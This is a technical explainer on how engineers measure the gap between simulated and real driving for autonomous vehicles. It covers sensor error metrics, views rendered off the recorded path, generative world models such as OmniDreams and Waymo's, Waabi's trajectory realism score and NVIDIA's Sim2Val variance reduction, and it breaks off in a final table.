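A single error figure combines bias, a constant offset, with scatter, the variation around the average. Suppose a surveyed panel stands exactly 50 m away, and the real lidar's readings are correct on average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Simulator A always returns 50.05 m. Simulator B is correct on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 5 cm. Both simulators have a root-mean-square error of 5 cm relative to the true distance.

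To separate the faults, engineers first subtract the average real reading from the average simulated one, which gives the bias. They then shift the simulated readings by that amount and measure what difference remains between the two distributions:

d = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx

F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, so d is the area between two cumulative curves and has the same unit as the readings.

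| Simulator | Root-mean-square error | Bias | Remaining difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady but offset | 5 cm | 5 cm | 1.6 cm |
| B, right on average but noisy | 5 cm | 0 cm | 2.4 cm |

The two faults affect a driving system differently. If the system estimates another car's speed from two lidar readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, the real sensor's scatter causes a typical error of 0.3 m/s. Simulator B causes a typical error of 0.7 m/s, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Simulator A causes no error, so the system estimates speed more accurately than it would in the real vehicle, which may help it pass a cut-in test. Real tracking software averages many points, which reduces the random errors but not the offset.

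Averages can also hide rare large errors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a mean error of 0.108 m in simulated lidar distances to obstacles, with a standard deviation of 0.179 m and a maximum of 1.068 m. Its camera checks covered distances of roughly 40 to 120 cm, so the figures don't apply directly to a road vehicle. But the maximum error was about ten times the mean, which is a reason to set separate limits for the mean and maximum errors.

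Engineers who tune a simulator to match reference measurements need to test it against a second set taken at other distances and angles and with other materials. Otherwise, they may tune the simulated lidar to one panel at 50 m and learn little about how well it reproduces returns from a dirty black car at 120 m.

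## Testing away from the recorded path

Engineers can check a simulated frame against real data only if a sensor recorded the same view. Closed-loop tests matter most when the ego vehicle swerves or an engineer changes another car's path, and in those cases there is usually no such recording. Lindström concludes that closed-loop simulation is the best reason to use neural rendering and also the setting where the real-to-sim gap is hardest to measure.

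An extrapolated view is a sensor view rendered from a position clearly off the recorded path. A change in timing can also cause problems, even if the ego vehicle stays on that path. If a new release brakes early, the vehicle may be 8 m behind its recorded position. Its sensors recorded the road and buildings from that spot a moment earlier, but the traffic has moved since. A car 3.5 m to the side and 10 m ahead of the recorded position appears 19 degrees off the direction of travel, but only 11 degrees off from 8 m further back. If the release instead accelerates until the other car is only 2 m ahead, the angle grows to 60 degrees, and the simulator may need to show parts of that car that no sensor recorded.

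### Why a result changes off the path

Suppose a detector misses a car after the ego vehicle moves 3 m to the left in simulation. The rendering may be worse from the new position, the side of the car now facing the camera may be missing from the log, or the car may be hard to detect from there even on a real road. The real vehicle would miss the car only in the last case.

Rendering gets worse partly because a nearly straight drive leaves depths uncertain. Suppose a signpost is 20 m away but the reconstructed scene puts it at 21 m. When a camera with focal length f moves sideways by d, a point at distance Z shifts across the image by

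f · d / Z

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a sideways distance d of 3 m, the post should shift by 150 pixels but shifts by only 143. The error grows in proportion to d. Neighbouring blobs with different depth errors also move apart, which breaks up surfaces that looked solid from the recorded path.

The driving task itself can also become harder. Lindström points out that a sideways shift may put the vehicle between lanes or close to the road's edge, where training data are scarce. Engineers can separate this effect from the simulator's errors if they have real data from the shifted position. Let R be a detector's score on real data, S its score on simulated data, and G = R − S the gap between them. The fall that an engineer sees in the simulator is then

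S(0) − S(d) = [R(0) − R(d)] + [G(d) − G(0)]

where 0 is the recorded path and d the distance from it. Suppose the detector scores 60 on real images and 55 on simulated ones on the path, and 52 and 38 from 3 m to the left. The simulated score falls by 17 points. Of these, 8 come from a situation that is truly harder and 9 from a wider gap between simulation and reality. Repeating the calculation for only those road users whose visible sides the log covers would show how much of the 9 points comes from missing surfaces.

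Without real data from the shifted position, R(d) is unknown. Engineers can instead use FID, which nearly doubled with a 2 m shift in the NeuRAD tests, and its correlation with detection agreement to judge how far a simulated vehicle may move from the recorded path. But that correlation was measured on withheld frames and may not hold far from the path, because renderings of withheld frames mostly contain blur, while shifted views can have holes and floating fragments. FID can also improve when a renderer replaces a car that has such defects with a realistic but wrong one.

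### The same road from another lane

A simulator can supply the missing reference images. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *XLD*, used CARLA to record six scenes along one path and along parallel paths 1, 2 and 4 m away. They trained nine reconstruction methods on the first path only and compared the rendered views with the true ones. These are four of the PSNR results, in decibels, for training with the front camera alone:

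| Method | On the path | 1 m away | 2 m away | 4 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVG (splatting) | 37.78 | 26.84 | 24.42 | 23.17 |
| UC-NeRF | 35.95 | 30.07 | 25.17 | 22.89 |
| EmerNeRF | 31.76 | 28.66 | 26.05 | 24.80 |
| Original Gaussian splatting | 30.87 | 23.26 | 22.01 | 19.17 |

PVG beat EmerNeRF by 6 dB on the recorded path but was worse at every tested distance from it. A developer who chose between them by their scores on withheld frames would have picked the worse one for a lane-change test. For original Gaussian splatting, the squared error 4 m from the path was about 15 times the error on it. Nearly two-thirds of the loss in decibels came in the first metre, so even a small swerve within a lane can make the simulated images less accurate.

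Side-facing cameras record surfaces that come into view when the front camera is shifted. Adding images from two of them to the training data raised UC-NeRF's score at 4 m from 22.89 to 26.87 dB. MARS and EmerNeRF also improved, but the splatting methods gained less than 1 dB.

CARLA gives the exact position of every camera, and nothing moves in these scenes. *Para-Lane* (Ni, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses real data instead. At 25 places, the team drove a sensor-equipped vehicle about 150 m along each of three parallel lanes of the same road, one after another. A lane is 3 to 4 m wide, so the outer lanes are 6 to 8 m apart, center to center.

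Drives made at different times need precise alignment, because a camera position that is slightly wrong looks like a rendering error. Ni and colleagues first matched the lidar data from all three drives, which reduced the average error in the combined map from 4.5 to 1.3 cm. They then fitted the camera images to that map. They trained each method on 200 images and tested it on 25, with these PSNR results in decibels:

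| Lanes used for training | Original Gaussian splatting | Scaffold-GS |
|---|---|---|
| The tested lane | 22.99 | 22.96 |
| One lane on each side of it | 18.74 | 19.20 |
| Two lanes on the same side of it | 17.85 | 18.62 |
| The neighbouring lane | 17.05 | 17.59 |
| The lane beyond that | 16.26 | 17.09 |

With the original splatting method, moving one lane over almost quadrupled the squared error, and moving a second lane over added comparatively little. Recording the road from both sides helped, even with the same number of images. A company that plans many lane-change tests on one stretch of motorway could therefore record it several times in different lanes.

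Some of the loss comes from differences between drives rather than from the renderer. Brightness and water stains on the road changed between drives, but the single-lane test avoided those changes because its images came from one drive. A second drive along the same lane would show how much of the loss they caused. For example, if a scene built from the first drive scored 20 dB against the second, weather and light would account for 3 of the 6 dB lost in the neighbouring lane.

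Ni and colleagues also masked out moving vehicles and pedestrians, because one vehicle cannot record a moving car from two lanes at once. Two instrumented vehicles driving side by side could do this. Both datasets report only image scores, so neither gives R(d) for a detector. Para-Lane has no 3D boxes for measuring a detector's accuracy, but researchers could already run a detector on the real and rendered views from the neighbouring lane and measure how closely the detections agree.

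### Repairing rendered views

Developers can clean up extrapolated views with a diffusion model, which has learned from large image collections what streets and vehicles normally look like. In *Difix3D+*, an NVIDIA-led team (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a fast image generator to do this in a single step. They found that rendering flaws resemble a moderate amount of the random noise that diffusion models learn to remove. On a noise scale with a maximum of 1,000, a setting of 200 worked best. A setting of 600 removed the flaws but changed the content of the scene, while a setting of 10 left most flaws in place. The model also receives the nearest recorded image, from which it can take colours and textures.

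Training requires pairs of flawed and clean images of the same view, which driving logs don't contain for shifted positions. The team created these pairs by reconstructing the scene twice. They built a scene from the log, rendered it from 1 to 6 m to the side, and built a second scene from those flawed renderings. They then rendered the second scene from the original path, where the log had a real image to pair with each rendering.

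Repairing each frame separately causes flicker, because the model may fill the same gap differently each time. Wu and colleagues therefore fit the scene to the repaired views as well, a process they call distillation. After every 1,500 fitting steps, the software moves the virtual cameras slightly towards the target position, renders and repairs the new views, and adds them to the training images. Because the cameras move gradually, each repair starts from a view that is already mostly correct. A final repair of each rendered image then sharpens any remaining blur.

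They tested these steps on Nerfbusters, a set of 12 general scenes rather than drives:

| Version | PSNR (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reconstruction | 17.29 dB | 134.65 |
| Repair of rendered images only | 17.40 dB | 49.87 |
| Repaired views added to the scene all at once | 17.97 dB | 75.94 |
| Repaired views added gradually | 18.08 dB | 63.77 |
| Gradual addition and final repair | 18.32 dB | 49.44 |

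Repairing the images alone made them look far more realistic (FID fell by almost two-thirds) but brought them hardly any closer to the real images (PSNR rose by only 0.11 dB). Adding the repaired views to the scene improved accuracy more, probably because a detail stays in the scene only if it fits several views at once.

The team built each of 20 driving scenes from the centre camera's images and compared the results with images from two other cameras on the same vehicle. The full method raised PSNR from 19.95 to 21.75 dB and lowered FID from 91.38 to 73.08. The test checks unseen views, but the two other cameras stayed on the recorded path and mostly faced other directions, so it is weak evidence of how well the method handles a 3 m lane shift.

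The final repair takes 76 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100. For six cameras recording ten images per second, it would take about 4.6 seconds for each second of driving, unless the developer spreads the work over several processors. Distillation without the final repair adds no such delay during the test.

### Completing a car from one image

The recording has larger gaps for moving traffic than for the street, because changing a car's path so that it cuts in can expose sides that no sensor recorded. HUGSIM replaces the car with one photographed from all sides, and MADrive replaces it with a similar car from a large image collection. The replacement's appearance comes from real images, but of a different car from the one recorded.

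*RECAST* describes a way to keep the recorded car. The software cuts the car out of one logged image, and a generator turns that cutout into a complete car made of Gaussian blobs. The software scales and rotates this car to fit the logged bounding box and lidar points, and adds a flat black blob underneath as a shadow.

The researchers adapted an existing generator, TRELLIS, using a new collection of about 20,000 real vehicles, each with 30 images taken from regular angles. For each vehicle, they gave the original TRELLIS four views and used the resulting 3D model as the training target. Removing poor models left 12,896 vehicles. They then trained the generator to reproduce these models from single images, including images degraded with blur, fog and missing parts. Because the training targets were partly generated, a mistake that TRELLIS makes with four views can survive in the adapted version.

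The benchmark uses nine scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, with all moving vehicles removed except one. That car cuts in, approaches head-on or stands facing the ego vehicle, each with two settings for distance and speed, which makes 54 runs of 16 seconds. The camera-based planner GTRS-Dense drove all of them, with these results for scenes built with the reconstruction method Street Gaussians:

| How the other car was made | Runs without a collision | Average of each run's shortest predicted time to collision |
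|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from the log | 12 of 54 (22%) | 0.80 s |
| Asset Harvester, another generator | 30 of 54 (56%) | 2.07 s |
| TRELLIS without adaptation | 33 of 54 (61%) | 2.12 s |
| RECAST | 34 of 54 (63%) | 2.15 s |

The difference between the reconstructed and RECAST cars was 41 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 56. Nearly all of that difference came from having a complete car. The special training produced one more collision-free run than unadapted TRELLIS.

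A plausible explanation is that the planner failed to recognise broken, half-missing cars and drove into them. But no real drives exist for these encounters, so nobody knows whether 63% is correct. A generated car could also be easier to recognise than the real one, for example because its paint is cleaner, which would make the planner look safer than it is. The method covers only vehicles so far, but the researchers plan to extend it to pedestrians.

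### OmniDreams and the Waymo World Model

Generative world models produce the whole view instead of repairing it. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, released in June 2026, starts from one real camera image and a text description of the weather and light. At each step, the simulator supplies a simplified drawing of what each camera would see from the ego vehicle's new position, with lane lines, traffic signs and boxes for other road users. The model turns the drawing into realistic video and uses its recent frames to keep the appearance consistent. It learned this from about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries.

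OmniDreams generates camera images but no lidar or radar data. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, one GB300 data-centre processor produces 68 frames per second for a front camera. With 16 of these processors, the model reaches 105 frames per second for each of four cameras. Those speeds depend on a simplified final stage for converting the model's output into images, which reduces quality somewhat. In a test with the front camera, a vehicle detector scored 0.376 with the simplified stage and 0.400 with the slower version.

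The four-camera model generates video in batches of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and the ego vehicle has to follow its existing plan until each batch ends. At 30 m/s it travels 16 m in that time, so this set-up can't show how quickly a system that replans ten times a second would respond to a sudden cut-in.

Consistency also declines during a run. NVIDIA measured it on 20-second runs with FVD, a version of FID for video, and the score worsened from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Before an extra training stage, the score for the last five seconds was 409.2. NVIDIA reports that runs of several minutes remain stable "without obvious visual collapse", which is a much weaker standard than keeping every sign and vehicle the same. The model has direct access to only about the last second of video, plus the first frame. If a van disappears behind a lorry for two seconds,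 the simulator still has the van's box, but the van may look different when it reappears.

NVIDIA replayed the same closed-loop drives in OmniDreams and in its reconstruction software, NuRec, and grouped them by average distance from the recorded path. Both produced similarly realistic video near the path, but further away NuRec's Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) worsened sharply while OmniDreams's stayed much steadier. This supports the claim that generated video looks realistic where reconstruction fails, but FVD doesn't measure whether the generated street matches the real one.

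NVIDIA also ran four driving models in both simulators, on 501 scenes. Both simulators ranked the models in the same order by number of incidents. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, but the evidence is weaker than that because the comparison used another simulator as its reference rather than real drives, and counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path. Three of the four models were also the same software with four, two and one cameras, which are easy to rank correctly, and the fourth was built from OmniDreams itself.

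The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, to draw on a much wider range of video than its own fleet has recorded. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's actions and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can use written instructions to change the weather or the entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into Waymo sensor data.

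Waymo says that the model stays realistic and consistent on routes very different from the recorded one, where Gaussian splatting breaks down. It also says that a more efficient version can simulate longer scenes. The company published example videos but no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

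### When invented detail is acceptable

There is a good case for generated content, since no fleet will record enough elephants, floods or wrong-way drivers to test against, and a driving system should be able to cope with them. Reconstructed scenes are also partly invented. A smeared car, for example, doesn't match what was on the street, and it may cause failures that would never happen on a road. Generated pedestrians can also move their legs and react to the ego vehicle, which most reconstructed ones can't.

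A repaired or generated image contains details nobody observed. If the model fills the gap behind a parked van with empty pavement, the test leaves out a child who was really standing there. Without the repair, a hole or smear in the image would have shown the engineer that data were missing. Waymo's announcement opens with a simulation that follows a real event and then "seamlessly transitions" to generated camera and lidar data. A safety assessor needs to know exactly when that switch happened.

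Generated scenes are also hard to measure because no 3D model specifies where each object is. One version of OmniDreams can animate an unusual animal that an engineer has painted into the first image, but the simulator has no bounding box for the animal, so it can't detect a collision with it. The ego vehicle could drive through the animal and still pass the test.

How much invented detail matters depends on what the test is meant to show. A test of whether the software brakes for a large animal can use any plausible road, provided the animal's position is known. But when testing whether a particular vehicle could have avoided a particular crash, an invented car in the next lane can reverse the answer. Engineers also can't use generated events to estimate how often a failure would occur in traffic, because they chose how often to generate those events.

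Engineers can test whether invented detail affected a result by running the same scenario with and without repair, or by having the model fill the gaps in ten different ways. If the vehicle stops safely in all ten versions, the missing detail probably didn't matter. If it crashes in three, the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the result. Ten safe stops still don't prove that the missing detail was irrelevant, because a model that rarely generates children behind vans may leave them out every time.

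### Reporting how far a run left its data

A test report should let the reader see which parts of a run rest on recorded data. For a simulated cut-in, it could contain entries like these, with invented values:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's sideways distance from the recorded path | 0.3 m when it began to brake, 1.8 m at the closest approach |
| Angle from which its camera viewed the other car | 60 degrees, compared with at most 25 in the log |
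| Share of the car's visible surface that a sensor had recorded | 90% when braking began, 55% at the closest approach |
| Repaired, completed or generated content | Car's right side completed; all images repaired from 2.1 s |
| Largest distance checked against real data | 1 m, in dry daylight, with the same detector |
| Result with other versions of the invented content | No collision in 9 of 10 runs |

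The values at the moments that decided the outcome matter more than averages over the run. In this example, when the vehicle began to brake, it was still close to the recorded path and most of the other car's visible surface came from the log, so the evidence that it detected the car in time is fairly good. The evidence about the closest approach is weak, because by then the vehicle was more than 1 m from the recorded path, which was farther than the team had checked.

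Teams should also report runs that go beyond the checked distance instead of dropping them. NVIDIA's rule does not count a crash that happens after the vehicle swerves 5 m off the recorded path, which favours software that swerves. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end safely within the checked distance, 2 end in a collision within it, and 8 go beyond it. The simulated collision rate is then between 2% and 10%, and the team needs more data to narrow it down.

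## Comparing real drives with their simulated copies

A simulated drive can be unrealistic even when its sensor data is realistic, because the simulated brakes may respond too quickly or the other cars may react differently. A paired test checks all of this together by having the same software release drive the same scenario once on the road and once in simulation. Engineers then compare where the vehicle went.

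### Running the same drive twice

Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, sets out a procedure for such tests. Raquel Urtasun is the founder and chief executive of Waabi, which uses it to check its simulator, Waabi World. For the motorway cut-in, it would work like this:

1. The ego vehicle drives the motorway and records its sensor data, its own motion and the software release it is running.
2. Engineers build a reconstructed scene from the log, including the other road users, the weather and the light.
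3. They choose a starting moment, such as two seconds before the other car begins to move over, and give the simulated vehicle the position and speed that the real one had then.
4. They load the same release and feed it the recorded data leading up to that moment.
5. The simulator takes over. It generates new sensor data, the driving system steers and brakes, a vehicle model calculates the resulting motion, and the other road users react. This loop typically runs for tens of seconds.
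6. Engineers compare the simulated trajectory with the real one.

The fourth step matters because a driving system uses stored information from the last few seconds. Software that starts without it needs several frames to detect that the other car is drifting sideways, so it would brake later than the real vehicle did. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi's trucks also record the state of the driving model, so the company can rewind a drive to a chosen moment and continue from there in simulation.

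The comparison has to account for time as well as position. If the real vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the simulated one does the same half a second later, both follow the same line along the road. Two seconds after the real vehicle began to brake, however, the simulated one is 3.5 m closer to a car ahead. A measure that compares only the shapes of the two paths would not detect this difference.

Engineers also need to know how much the real vehicle varies from run to run. If five repeats of a manoeuvre on a test track finish as much as 0.5 m apart, a simulated run that finishes 0.4 m from one of them has no detectable error. On a public road, engineers get only one real run of each scenario, but they can repeat the simulation and check whether the real trajectory falls within the spread of the simulated ones.

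### Why matching statistics are not enough

Researchers have also judged simulators by checking whether speeds, accelerations, hard braking and close passes have similar overall distributions in simulated and real drives. This doesn't require matching scenarios, so it also works for generated traffic with no recorded counterpart.

Urtasun objects that two sets of drives can have the same distributions yet differ in every individual situation. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard in 20 of 1,000 real drives and in 20 of their 1,000 simulated copies. It may have braked on the road for scraps of tyre that it mistook for obstacles, but in the simulator because it detected pedestrians who weren't there in crowded streets. The totals match, but the two groups of 20 might have no drive in common. An engineer relying on the simulator would work on the pedestrian fault and never learn about the tyre scraps.

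If every simulated drive matches the real drive it copies, the distributions for those drives also match, but the distributions can match even when individual drives don't. Comparing distributions can therefore reveal a bad simulator, such as one in which vehicles brake twice as often as they should, but it can't show that a particular simulated failure would also happen in reality.

### Waabi's realism score

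Waabi condenses its paired tests into one number:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The distance is the gap between the real and simulated trajectories. In March 2025, Urtasun reported an average score of 99.7%, with five examples:

| What the truck did | Score |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes to give room to a vehicle on the shoulder, then moved back | 99.8% |
| Let other vehicles merge | 99.7% |
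| Changed lanes to take an exit | 99.3% |
| Changed lanes to make room for merging traffic | 99.3% |
| Changed lanes because of a slow truck, then moved back | 99.0% |

The five examples average 99.4%, so their relative distance is almost twice the overall figure of 0.3%. This may be because the full set contains many simpler drives in which the truck follows its lane.

Urtasun gives neither the number of pairs nor the length by which Waabi divides the distance. Without the second figure, the score can't be converted into metres:

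| If Waabi divides by | Length | A relative distance of 0.3% is |
|---|---|---|
| The distance driven in 10 seconds at 30 m/s | 300 m | 0.9 m |
| The distance driven in 30 seconds at 30 m/s | 900 m | 2.7 m |
| The width of a US motorway lane | 3.7 m | 1 cm |

Dividing the position error by the distance driven gives 0.9 m over 300 m. This error is harmless on an empty road. In traffic, its direction matters. Along the direction of travel, 0.9 m is a difference of 0.03 seconds at about 30 m/s, but a sideways error of the same size can change the result of a test. A truck 2.6 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.55 m to spare on each side, so a shift of 0.9 m puts it 0.35 m into the next lane, where there may be another car.

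Averaging over time can hide even larger errors. Suppose a truck drives at 30 m/s for 20 seconds, and in the last two seconds the real truck brakes at 4 m/s² for an emergency while the simulated one doesn't brake. They end up 8 m apart, but the average gap over the whole run is only 0.27 m. That is about 0.05% of the 592 m the real truck drove, so the score is 99.95%. Waabi may calculate the score in a way that avoids this problem, but the published formula doesn't prevent it.

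### What an outcome measure can and cannot show

Waabi makes a good case for comparing the trajectories of real and simulated drives. Image scores can be poor guides to how a driving system will behave, and detection agreement tests only the perception software. A trajectory also reflects computing delays, other drivers' reactions and details of the vehicle such as gear shifts. The method works for generative world models too, because it needs only a trajectory, not a 3D scene. It also addresses what a safety engineer ultimately wants to know, whether the vehicle would have done the same thing on the road.

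A close match between real and simulated drives can be weak evidence of realism, because most driving is easy to reproduce. A truck following a clear lane at constant speed takes almost the same path in a crude simulator as in an excellent one. Publishing the score of a deliberately simple simulator on the same drives would provide a baseline. If a simulator that used perfect object lists instead of simulated sensor data, along with basic vehicle physics, scored 99.6%, then a score of 99.7% for the full simulator would be little evidence that its sensor simulation is realistic.

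Errors can also cancel. If the simulated camera images delay detection of another car by 0.2 seconds and the simulated brakes respond 0.2 seconds too fast, the simulated trajectory still matches the real one. It would not match in a scenario where the vehicle has to steer instead of brake, because the brake error would no longer offset the detection delay.

A high-scoring run also stays close to the recorded path, so it provides almost no evidence about extrapolated views.

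Rare events are the largest gap in the evidence. Urtasun estimates that life-threatening crashes happen about once in 10 million miles of human driving, so nearly all pairs from public roads show ordinary driving. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road miles also applies to pairs. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator reverses the result of fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous encounters, a developer would need about 3,000 real dangerous encounters with no reversals. Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving. It may well be good evidence for lane changes and merges like those in the five examples, but none of the examples is comparable to a collision at motorway speed.

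Developers can get some of the missing pairs of real and simulated drives by specifying scenarios in simulation first and then running matching ones with a real vehicle. Fremont and others did this, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. A team could, for example, stage a few of the most dangerous simulated cut-ins on a test track.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that other companies don't share similar measurements. Waymo told Axios that its world model is the most realistic so far, according to internal benchmarks, and pointed to its safety record on the road. That record doesn't show that the simulator is realistic, because a fleet can drive safely even if its simulator is poor.

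### NVIDIA's figure of 83%

NVIDIA states that runs in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator, reduced the variance of important real-world measurements by up to 83%. The figure comes from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers that describes the simulator only as an internal one based on neural reconstruction.

The paper is about estimating averages from few real drives. Suppose engineers want to know how close a vehicle typically comes to other vehicles at intersections. They have n real drives, each with a measured distance F and a simulated counterpart G, and k further simulated drives with distances G′. They calculate

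estimate = average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G′

The second term uses the plentiful simulated drives, and the first corrects for the difference between simulation and reality. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. A correlation of 1 means that one result predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it is no help.

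At intersections, the team had 138 real drives paired with simulated copies, plus 781 additional simulated drives, all with the same driving policy. The correlation between the paired results was 0.995. Real drives alone gave an average closest distance of 10.6, presumably in metres, with a 95% margin of about 2.0. Adding the simulated drives gave an average of 9.6 with a margin of about 0.8, and reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. The team would have needed 807 real drives to reach that precision without simulation.

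At intersections, the variance for distance from the lane centre fell by 81.7%. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the reductions were 69.5% and 74.3%. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only about 85% with these numbers of drives, so the best results are close to the limit.

These are the strongest published figures linking AlpaSim to real driving, but a high correlation can coexist with errors that matter in a safety test. The closest distance varied widely between intersections, with a standard deviation of about 12 m, because some were busy and others nearly empty. At a correlation of 0.995, the part that the simulator failed to predict still has a standard deviation of

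12 × √(1 − 0.995²) = 1.2 m

An error of 1.2 m hardly affects an average over hundreds of drives, but in a single drive it can turn a near miss into a crash. On curved roads, the same calculation gives an error of more than 4 m. Constant errors also don't lower the correlation, so a simulator that always left 2 m too much room would have a correlation of 1. The method would correct the average, but each simulated drive would still be wrong by 2 m.

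Luo and colleagues state that their method covers averages, not rare, severe outcomes. It also assumes that the drives are a random sample of the conditions of interest, but developers tend to collect unusual or dangerous ones. A poor simulator can't do much harm to the estimate. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and adding simulated runs left the variance of the estimate almost unchanged.

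A follow-up, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), removes the need to pair real drives with simulated ones. In place of the matching simulated drives, it uses predictions from a neural network trained on results from other regions or earlier software versions. This reduced variance by up to 38.4%. However, the driving experiment behind that figure used AlpaSim results as a stand-in for real performance, and the other experiment measured prediction errors on recorded clips, so neither provides a second comparison between AlpaSim and real driving.

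### A real truck among virtual cars

Mixed-reality testing combines real and simulated driving in a single run, with a real truck driving on a closed track while a simulator adds virtual traffic to its sensor data. According to Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, the company alters the truck's lidar and camera data as they arrive and passes the result to the full onboard software, so the truck brakes or steers for vehicles that aren't there. Engineers can also change virtual traffic lights or move a construction zone during the run. Waabi had been using the method for about two years by July 2025, according to Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025).

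Engineers can test a cut-in by putting a virtual car 5 m ahead of a real loaded truck, without risking a collision. The brakes, tyres, road surface and computing delays are real, so the test gives good evidence of how far the truck travels once the software commands braking. It gives weaker evidence of when the software would detect a real car, because the simulator generates the virtual car's image and lidar points.

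The virtual car also has to fit the real scene. It must pass behind real objects that are closer to the sensors, stay in place in the image as the truck pitches forward under braking, and appear in the data from every sensor, including any radar.

Engineers can use mixed-reality runs to find the source of an error. If a fully simulated truck stops 3 m short of the virtual car but the real truck stops 1 m short, the likely cause of the difference is the simulated brakes or computing delays, because the same simulator drew the car in both runs.

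### The same tests in four set-ups

Two older projects, now mainly of historical interest, compared or combined simulation with physical driving. VISTA 2.0, published in 2022, generated sensor data from real recordings, simulated the vehicle's motion, and included deployment on a full-size car. In 2023, Stocco and colleagues compared lane-keeping software on a small physical car and in a virtual copy of it. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite that study among the evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle.

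*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* extended this approach in 2025. The researchers used a small car with a camera and a short-range depth sensor, which they treated as a lidar, on indoor tracks with two obstacles. They tested a neural network that steered from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with the lidar. Each system drove in up to four set-ups: fully real, fully simulated, a real car with entirely simulated sensor data, and mixed reality.

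On an easy course, neither system ever failed. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road on a harder course and in a second, unfamiliar room:

| Course and driving system | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder course, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
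| Second room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Second room, modular system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the same simulator gave a false alarm for the camera network and false confidence in the modular system. For the camera network, the error also changed direction between rooms. A developer therefore can't correct for a simulator's errors by assuming that it is always too strict or always too lenient.

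Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and it turned left much more tightly. Using the real car with simulated sensor data removed nearly all of these movement errors, but the camera network still failed every time on the harder course. The simulated images were therefore enough to cause the failures.

The researchers bypassed the modular system's perception and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The failures in real driving had come from late or faulty detection, which the simulated lidar data did not reproduce.

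There were few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in real and simulated drives, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur by chance about once in 13 experiments. For the camera network, a split as uneven as the observed five failures to none would occur only about once in 126.

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every case, but the conditions were favourable because the car moved at under 1 m/s and the obstacles stood still. Even so, when two virtual obstacles stood side by side, the overlap between their outlines and those of real obstacles in the camera image fell from 0.75 at a distance of 40 cm to 0.29 at 160 cm. The tests did not cover motorway conditions, where the virtual car may be 100 m away and moving.

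The virtual copy was also built by hand in a game engine rather than reconstructed from a log, and the researchers acknowledge that its plain graphics may have exaggerated the differences. But the Cam2Sim test, which used a full-size car, showed a similar pattern, with failures only under game-engine graphics.

### Building with real data and testing with it

Few comparisons end with a real vehicle passing or failing. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature from 2018 onwards and, of the 4,195 publications they found, selected 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in testing. About 76% of these studies try to reduce the gap, and 94% report some kind of validation or measurement.

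The second figure covers very different kinds of evidence. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one of the four categories, which range from sensor data to safety outcomes, and just three used all four. Collision rates appear in 26 studies, and eight report how often a system passes, fails or has to hand over control. The figure also leaves out company reports, because the search was limited to peer-reviewed work.

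The study's most useful contribution is to distinguish between using real data to build a simulator and using it to test whether the simulator is right. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify six parts of each experiment twice, once for the proposed method and once for whatever the researchers compare it with. The parts are the scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's movement and its control computer.

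Reconstructing a street from a real log makes the simulated street realistic, but it doesn't show that a driving system will behave correctly there. Comparing rendered images with real frames withheld from the reconstruction tests the images, but not how a vehicle drives. To support a claim about braking, a team has to compare the simulated vehicle's braking with a real vehicle's. Of the 235 studies, 55 used a reference that was real in all three main areas, which are the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle. In 40 studies, the reference included none of the three.

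A paired test uses the same log to build the simulation and to check it, which can make a simulator look better than it is. For example, if the other cars replay their logged paths, the simulated drive can match the real one even though the simulated traffic doesn't react to anything. Developers should also score the simulator on different drives from the ones they use to tune its brakes or traffic.

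Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that report every combination of passing and failing. An invented set of 1,000 pairs shows what an average can hide:

| | Passed on the road | Failed on the road |
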